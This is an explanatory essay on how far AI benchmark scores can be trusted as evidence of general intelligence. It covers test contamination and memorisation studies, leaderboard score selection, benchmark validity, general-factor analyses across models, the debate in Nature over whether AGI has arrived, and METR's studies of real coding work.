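The most direct check for test material in training data is to search the training text for runs of words that also occur in the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check. The researchers compared 1,535 tasks for training AI agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, about five million pairs in all, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning.

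The comparison did not include the reference answers, so it could have missed a training task that contained an answer without its question. The check also covered only the new tasks, and a model may have learned test items from other text earlier in its training. The leading companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually cannot search it and have to infer contamination from how a model behaves.

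### A newly written twin test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models had memorised these problems. For comparison, the researchers had people write GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems of the same kind, without using language models. They kept the new problems private.

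A twin test works only if it is as hard as the original. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers, and discarded any problem on which a second person reached a different answer. People picked out one new problem from among four old ones 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved 4.1 of the old problems on average and 4.4 of the new ones. Two language models too old to have learned from GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

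The researchers tested the leading models of mid-2024 and many smaller ones. The largest drop in accuracy on the new problems was about 8%. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models lost some accuracy, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or none. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it could do arithmetic, though not as well as its GSM8K score suggested.

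If memorisation caused these drops, the models whose scores fell most should be the most likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K. They tended to be, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model's score fell a lot although it was unlikely to reproduce the text, and the Llemma models' scores fell little although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or chose the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

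They also suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems even when they have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data of that model alone. But the formula above suggests another explanation, that memorised answers add little to a strong model's score. A model that can solve 95% of such problems and has memorised half of GSM8K gains only 2.5 points from memory, and GSM1k may be slightly easier, which would hide part of the loss. The results show that the best models' GSM8K scores were about right, but those models may still have memorised many of the answers.

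Twin tests cannot detect training on the test task either, because practice helps equally on the old and new problems. They also become less useful once they are public, because new models can train on them. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025.

### What models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 public Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task begins with an issue, usually a bug report, that the project's programmers had already resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and it must change the code to pass tests that it cannot see. Some tests fail unless the model has fixed the problem, and others check that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench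 Verified.

The issues and fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public, so models may have learned them in training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch, the best result was 53% according to the paper's text, though its chart seems to show 56%. The models also did worse on newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects. These differences remained when the researchers excluded issues that mentioned a file.

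In a second experiment, the researchers deleted the functions that the original repair had changed and asked models to write them again. They counted how many sequences of five tokens (words or pieces of words) matched the original. The highest overlap was 34.9% for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% for the more recent issues from the same projects. In a third experiment, they showed eight models only the code that came before a repair. The models reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks. Some of those passages may have been easy to guess, and they did not repeat this experiment on unfamiliar tasks.

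An experienced developer on one of these projects could also use their expertise to name the right file from a bug report. The overlap in the rewritten functions is better evidence that models had memorised particular repairs, but Liang and colleagues did not measure how much this memorisation raised the models' scores. Memory probes can also miss contamination, since a model may use a remembered solution on the real task but fail to reproduce it when asked.

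### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

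In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow. For example, the tests for one task use a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different name fails. In 26 tasks the tests were too broad. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also check the fixes for two others. The remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that were difficult for o3, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the record.

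Memory is especially useful when a task requires something its description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly mention. The model's reasoning correctly stated that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. These 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise in the record score. That may be a coincidence, since earlier models could have solved many of the same tasks.

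OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 rounds. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini produced details of the description and the exact repair. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the most serious cases for this.

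OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It also claimed that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. The evidence for this broader claim is weaker. The examples show that some tasks had leaked into training, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added to its score.

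Epoch AI now labels the SWE-bench Verified benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in the replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too, because of the broken tasks described earlier.

### Altered tasks and newer tasks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models depend on familiar code. They rewrote the text of each issue, renamed the project's files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the part near the bug. A class called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite" everywhere. The program still did the same things and had the same bug.

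| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The new names caused most of the drop in scores. On their own, they lowered the first three models' scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points, while rewriting the issue lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by two points and did not lower those of the GPT models. Models also had to search much more, and one needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same repair.

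The scores may have fallen because the models could no longer use what they remembered, or because the odd names made the code harder for anyone to understand. To test this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) in both the original and altered versions. This weakly supports the first explanation. If its score had fallen by about a quarter, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 of the altered tasks, and a difference of four or five tasks could easily be chance.

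A separate experiment gives a rough check. Human experts gave the models hints about each task and judged whether the models recalled anything they had not been told. Every model recalled details of the repair or its tests in more than 18% of the tasks. If each model had memorised 18% of the tasks and solved all of those, the formula above would put true ability at 32% for GPT-5.1, 35% for GPT-5.4-mini and 67% for DeepSeek's model, close to their scores on the altered tasks. The match may be partly luck, because a model that recalls a repair after several hints may not use it when working alone.

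One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on the old tasks and 17.3% on the new ones. We cannot attribute the whole difference of almost 30 points to contamination, because the new tasks may be much harder. Training on old tasks can also raise scores on new ones that closely resemble them.

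Researchers can also change a problem so that it has a different answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) presents a Chinese-language test of this kind, using simple, well-known problems with slightly altered conditions. The leading models of the time lost more than half of their performance on some of these problems. A model that gives the familiar answer to a changed problem is relying on memory, but it may also have treated the change as a typo. The test shows that models can be careless with familiar problems, but it does not measure how many benchmark answers they have memorised.

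Chen and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones may depend less on familiar names. Of the four models, DeepSeek's scored highest, and its score fell the least.

### Practising the test task

A language model can be trained on questions similar to those in a benchmark without having seen the benchmark itself, much as a student practises for an exam. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it can make comparisons between models misleading.

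Researchers tested 56 base models, which developers have not yet adapted for conversation. Among models trained with equal computing power, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training, both gaps shrank to about half a point. This training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

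Leaked answers could not easily explain the original gap on MMLU. The researchers used two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school questions unrelated to ARC-AGI). Normally, the tester calculates which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In this format, newer models were no better than older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. For a given amount of computing power, newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests but not much more knowledgeable.

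The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics examples teaches some mathematics as well as the format of the questions. The older models caught up after this training, which shows that they could learn the skill, but the newer models' skill may have been just as real.

Practice can also change which family of models looks best. Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but once all three had the same preparation, they performed about equally for the computing power used to train them. By the researchers' measure, giving models the same preparation also made progress since November 2023 look one-sixth as large. That measure compares models trained with the same computing power, so it leaves out improvement from training larger models for longer.

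These models are from 2024 or earlier, and the effect may be larger or smaller today. The method also requires researchers to train every model themselves, which they can rarely do with the leading commercial ones. Practice still matters for AGI forecasts, because a high score on a type of question the model has practised is weak evidence of how well it would do on types it has not.

### Choosing which scores to publish

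A developer can raise a published score without changing the model by running a test several times and reporting the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this was possible on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model's rating depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

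The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could change its rating. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was noise, but a company with both results could publish the higher one.

If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of a single rating is about 11 points. The best of several ratings of the same model is then expected to exceed its true rating by

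- 6 points with two attempts (0.56 × 11);
- 17 points with ten attempts (1.54 × 11);
- 22 points with 27 attempts (2.0 × 11).

On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the votes instead of 50%. Users would hardly notice the difference, but it can move a model past several competitors.

Companies normally test versions that differ, which raises the possible gain. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Part of such a gain may be real, since the company may have found a better version. The paper's simulations give no clear estimate of the total effect, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

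Companies with more models on the site also collect more of its users' questions, which they can use for training. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks.

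Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. But their experiment with identical models does not depend on anyone's motives and would give a similar result on any noisy test. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish the result of every version a company submits, because the number of hidden attempts matters, as it does with selected demonstrations.

### What leaked answers cannot explain

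Contamination inflated many scores but accounts for a limited part of them. The four models in Chen and colleagues' study kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores after the alterations. GPT-5.4-mini also solved 19 real programming tasks that did not exist when OpenAI released it.

The rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 is much too large for leaked answers to explain. OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 original problems, though there is no evidence that it trained GPT-6 Astra on them. If it had, and Astra could otherwise solve only the 6.3% that o4-mini solved in 2025, Astra would be expected to solve those 28 problems and 6.3% of the other 20, for a score of 61%. It scored 97.6%. The two Erdős problems that Astra solved had no known solutions to leak.

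Developers can prepare a model for a test even when its questions are secret. They know that FrontierMath contains difficult problems with answers a program can check, so they can train the model on thousands of similar ones. A model that then solves new problems of this type has a real mathematical ability, but it may still fail at work that is harder to turn into practice questions, such as deciding which problem is worth solving.

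## What a score says about general intelligence

If a model has memorised none of GSM8K, a high score is good evidence that it can do school arithmetic. There may still be almost no evidence that a model with this skill has general intelligence.

### From a score to a skill

Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as openness directly, so they have long had to ask whether their questionnaires measure what they are supposed to. They call this the question of validity, and it has several parts.

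A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. GSM8K consists of word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic. These are suitable for a test of school word problems, but not for a test of mathematics, which also includes geometry and proof.

A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores agree with an independent measure of what people care about. GSM8K would have it if models with higher scores also made fewer mistakes when helping real pupils with their homework.

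Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about an underlying ability. The other two kinds of validity contribute to it, as does the pattern of correlations with other tests. If GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning, its scores should correlate with scores on other mathematics tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on unrelated tests, such as history quizzes (discriminant validity).

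In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K as a worked example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised its scores. Its creators also described it as useful for probing informal reasoning, but a model can fail a problem because it misread the text or multiplied incorrectly. The creators gave their own model a calculator to deal with arithmetic errors. Bean and colleagues would build this into the test by letting a model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7, which the marking program would evaluate. They also want researchers to justify separately any claim that extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

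A test's choice of problems can limit what its score shows, even about arithmetic. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers, which language models get wrong more often.

### How well 445 benchmarks support their claims

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how benchmark makers justify their claims. They began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Then 29 experts read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A reviewer answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from its results.

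| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence or argument that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| A statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when authors gave a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases, as with "harmlessness". Authors also often chose items for convenience, with 12.3% of the benchmarks using only easily available data and another 27.0% using it in part.

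Bean and colleagues report that nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area. That is less damning than it sounds, because a benchmark with an independent 60% chance of following each of five good practices has only an 8% chance of following all five. The reviewers also judged benchmarks by what their authors had written, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has explained why. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which now include some of the most cited. Still, almost half of the articles didn't justify even the first inference, from the score to the skill.

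### Why no set of tasks can stand for everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and others, makes the best-known argument against the second inference. The title refers to a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. After walking through many rooms, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

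Raji and her co-authors criticised the practice of treating popular benchmarks, such as the photograph collection ImageNet, as measures of general vision or general language understanding. Any benchmark has a finite set of items, which somebody chose at a particular time for particular reasons. A high score shows that a system can do tasks like those. Adding another thousand tasks makes the benchmark larger but still leaves out most of the world.

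Pollsters can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand because they know roughly who the voters are and can sample them at random. Benchmark designers can't sample all cognitive tasks this way because nobody has a list of them. Only 17.1% of the 445 benchmarks used any random sampling, and those that did had first defined a much narrower range of tasks.

Two recent papers put this in mathematical terms. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task t drawn from a distribution Q:

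generality = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. Which of two models is more general can depend on Q. Suppose model A scores 90% on writing and 30% on planning, while model B scores 60% on both. If 80% of the tasks are writing and 20% are planning, A's generality is 78% and B's is 60%. If those proportions are reversed, A's generality falls to 42% and B's stays at 60%.

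Dhar and colleagues recommend measuring generality instead of intelligence, because researchers cannot agree on what intelligence is. Raji's argument still applies, since people who disagree about intelligence will probably disagree about which tasks belong in Q. Dhar and colleagues also point out that two models may have the same average although one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest.

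*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that timelines for AGI have no formal meaning unless they refer to a distribution of tasks. A forecaster can accept that and name one, as the Forecasting Research Institute does when it asks about the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Raji's objection rules out a test of everything, but it does not rule out a test that fairly samples the tasks in a stated range of work.

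### Why an IQ test carries more information about a person

An IQ test is also a small collection of odd tasks, yet psychologists use it to predict how people will do at school and at work. This is justified because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises later evidence that a single dimension, the general factor or g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of different tests. It also reports that estimates of g from two independently constructed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

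If two tests have a correlation of 0.7 among people, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one can be expected to score 1.4 standard deviations above average on the other. If the correlation is zero, the best guess for the second test is an average score. So an IQ of 130 supports predictions about a person's untested abilities only because researchers have measured these correlations in people. A chatbot's score of 130 on the same test can't support such predictions until someone has measured the correlations among chatbots.

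Researchers disagree about what g means even in people. It may reflect a single capacity, such as the efficiency of the brain. Or each test may draw on many separate abilities, with enough overlap between tests to make the scores correlate. Krakauer distinguishes the well-established statistical pattern from the unestablished claim that it has a single cause.

### The general factor across models

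Several researchers have looked for such correlations among language models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public website that ran the same tests on thousands of freely available models. Krakauer used the published scores of well-known models on five tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, the programming test HumanEval and the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used the scores of 4,395 models from the leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and tracking shuffled objects. The table's shares for Kearns's data are calculated from the published eigenvalues, which measure how much variation a factor accounts for.

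| Study | Models | Average correlation between tests | Variation on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, in Kearns | 591 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 0.82 | 90% |
| Krakauer, release date removed | 19 | 0.71 | 77% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 0.64 | About 62% |
| Kearns, model size removed | 4,395 | 0.48 | About 49% |

All three studies found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, often more consistently than people do. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to give each model a single number.

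However, the studies cover a narrow range of abilities. Nearly all the tests consist of short written questions with answers that a program can check. A general factor among these tests is evidence about performance on similar tests. It cannot show that a model that does well on them would also be good at running a six-month project, because the analysis included no scores for that.

Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later figure comes from four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change. The newest models also scored close to the maximum on several of these tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

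Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off between specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden, but the method produces negative correlations on its own. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, as these do, the remainders of each model's five scores after the factor is removed must add up to roughly zero, so a model above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, so we would expect a value close to −0.24 with or without specialisation. The remaining positive correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) is better evidence that some tests share a narrower skill, though it too comes from only 19 models.

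### Ability, size or shared training

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a statistical program that looks for one common dimension may simply rediscover how large each model is. To separate the two, Kearns adds size to the analysis and uses an S-shaped curve to relate ability to scores:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

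This is the same logistic curve as before, with ability θ, difficulty β and slope α, plus an allowance c for blind guessing. In Kearns's full version, θ is made up of several abilities, each of which depends on the logarithm of the model's size.

An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns's model instead had three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, judgements about meaning such as sarcasm, and reasoning over many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

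The thesis contains evidence against this conclusion. Kearns also ran the analysis with the S-shaped curve but without size, and got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). So the curve, rather than the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In a separate check that removed the effect of size from every score, the first factor shrank only from about 62% to 49% of the variation.

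Kearns then tested how well each method could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Using abilities estimated from the other 18 tasks reduced the error to 1.47 with an existing method and to 1.16 with the new one. The difference between these two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The improvement over size alone is much larger, so scores on other tests contain information that size does not.

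That information may still be about scale. Kearns measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network, but two models with the same number can be trained on very different amounts of text. Many models on the leaderboard are also modified copies of the same few originals, so they are not independent. Ilić and Gignac removed thousands of near-duplicates for this reason, but Kearns kept almost every model.

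Size and ability partly overlap as explanations. If larger networks reason better because they are larger, size is a cause of their ability, much as schooling is a cause of a person's. Shared training is a bigger problem for AGI forecasts. Developers all know which tests matter and prepare their models for mathematics, code and exam questions together, so a company with more money and data will raise all these scores at once. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of the apparent lead of newer models on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared when older models got the same preparation. A general factor that reflects preparation will not predict performance on work nobody prepared the models for. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac drew a similar distinction and thought their results were better described as achievement, meaning what a model has learned, than as intelligence.

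Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving many models a kind of task that no developer had trained for. If the general factor predicted the results well among models of similar size and training, it would look much more like a general ability.

### Uneven profiles

Models' scores could fit a single general factor perfectly without any of the models being generally intelligent. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on mathematics, and 1%, 2% and 3% on a test of long-term memory. The correlation between the tests is 1, and one factor explains all the variation, yet all three models have almost no long-term memory. Correlations describe how models differ from each other, while AGI depends on how each of a model's abilities compares with a person's.

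The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who compared ChatGPT in 2023 to a space alien that could suddenly communicate with us. If its intelligence was not human, he asked, what kind was it? One way to answer is to list human abilities and test them one at a time. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others did this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities:

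- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
- reasoning about new problems, and working memory;
- storing long-term memories, and retrieving them accurately;
- visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

Each ability counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but, like GPT-4, scored zero for storing long-term memories. A user could explain a project to it one day and have to explain it again the next.

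The theory doesn't require equal weights, and changing them changes the total. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5's total would fall to 52% (57/110). If mathematics and reading/writing each counted double instead, it would rise to 64% (77/120). Adding up the scores also lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would get 90%, although it could not learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks. Multiplying the ten scores would give the same system zero, which seems just as wrong for something so capable. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting the parts of a composite ability separately, and here the ten scores are more useful than any single total.

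Critics also object that tests of human cognition may not measure the same abilities in a machine, and there is some evidence for this. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to group the leaderboard's tests by abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and could not get an acceptable fit to the models' scores. This makes it harder to infer from a model's working-memory score how well it uses memory in other ways. It is less of a problem for the list of abilities itself, because people who define AGI as matching human abilities need a list of human abilities, whether or not machines' abilities divide up in the same way.

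### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that there is clear evidence AGI already exists (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once we stop judging them by human-centred ones.

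Chen and colleagues argue that we judge people's intelligence by what they can do, giving more weight to more demanding achievements, and never examine their brains or test every skill first. Erika Johnson, who summarised the argument for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy, as in a Turing test. The expert level includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes, so reaching it cannot be a requirement for AGI. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two levels.

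*Nature* also published a short reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term used to mean flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, which high benchmark scores do not establish. They accept that a general intelligence would probably do well on benchmarks, but say that a system can do well without being generally intelligent. In medical studies they cite, models kept giving correct answers when key inputs were missing, and became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

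They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from those without, even ones they have never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. In an experiment on judging news sources, language models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

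Chen and colleagues are right that it would be unfair to demand perfection or universal expertise from a machine when no person has either. But we can infer less from a machine's score than from a person's. We can infer a lot from someone's olympiad medal because we know how abilities go together in people. Mancoridis and colleagues showed that a machine may pass an exam that works for people while misunderstanding the subject in ways no person would. The correlations among models cover too few kinds of task to establish how abilities go together in machines. The Turing test is also poor evidence for the lowest level, since judges took ELIZA for a human about as often as they did GPT-4o.

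The reply also has weaknesses. Evidence that falls short of proof can still make a conclusion much more likely, and success on hundreds of varied tests is at least some evidence of generality. The argument about pigeons would count against behavioural tests only if the difference in process never showed up in behaviour. In the news experiment it showed up as misplaced confidence, so a better test could measure it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that is an economist's forecast based on assumptions about how many tasks AI can do and how quickly firms will adopt it, not a measurement of what models can do. They dismiss AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, but that description also fits much human mathematics.

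*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and says AGI is impossible, because building it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics cannot adequately model. If that were true, no benchmark score could be evidence that AGI is near. But the argument holds only if matching human performance requires a model of such a system. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling the human brain, so a defender of the argument has to explain why other cognitive tasks are different.

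The two sides in *Nature* could agree on every test result and still disagree about AGI if they define general intelligence differently. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on IQ tests, but he could not live independently. If he was generally intelligent, GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories does not rule out general intelligence, and Chen and colleagues have a reasonable case. If general intelligence means being able to learn an unfamiliar job and keep doing it, the score does rule it out. The second meaning is the relevant one for a forecast about employment, whichever is the better definition.

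## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A forecast about employment depends on whether AI systems with higher scores also do more useful work. Scores might only rank models correctly, or they might also measure how much more useful one is than another. If one model scores 40% on a programming benchmark and its successor scores 80%, the successor is probably more useful, but it may not do twice as much of a programmer's job.

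### What benchmark tasks leave out

Suppose a customer tells a software company that its export button "sometimes doesn't work". A programmer has to ask what the customer expected, discover that a colleague changed the date format last month, agree with that colleague on a solution, and write code that others can maintain for years. A benchmark task based on this episode would contain a description of the bug, a copy of the code and some tests. It would leave out the unclear goal, months of project history, the other people and any aspect of quality that software cannot grade.

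A benchmark task can also be harder than the real job because the model has no colleagues to consult. OpenAI points out in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that programmers write bug reports and proposed changes for each other, often during long exchanges. This helps explain why some of the benchmark's tests require details missing from the instructions. The model has to guess details that a programmer could ask for.

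### Whether programmers would accept the code

METR (2026) examined how much of the code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would be good enough for the projects it was written for. Four programmers who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

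They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. After this correction, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and roughly half of the code that had passed the tests was not good enough to merge. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the bug.

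The tests also missed a difference in code quality between models. GPT-5 passed them on 61 of the 95 tasks, about as many as Claude Opus 4 (60) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but the maintainers found more quality problems in its code.

The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. It also found that scores based on the maintainers' judgments rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on the tests. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, this difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

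### Developers who felt faster than they were

In an earlier randomised trial, METR tested whether AI helps experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without access to AI. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code could not make AI look better.

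The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction in working time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

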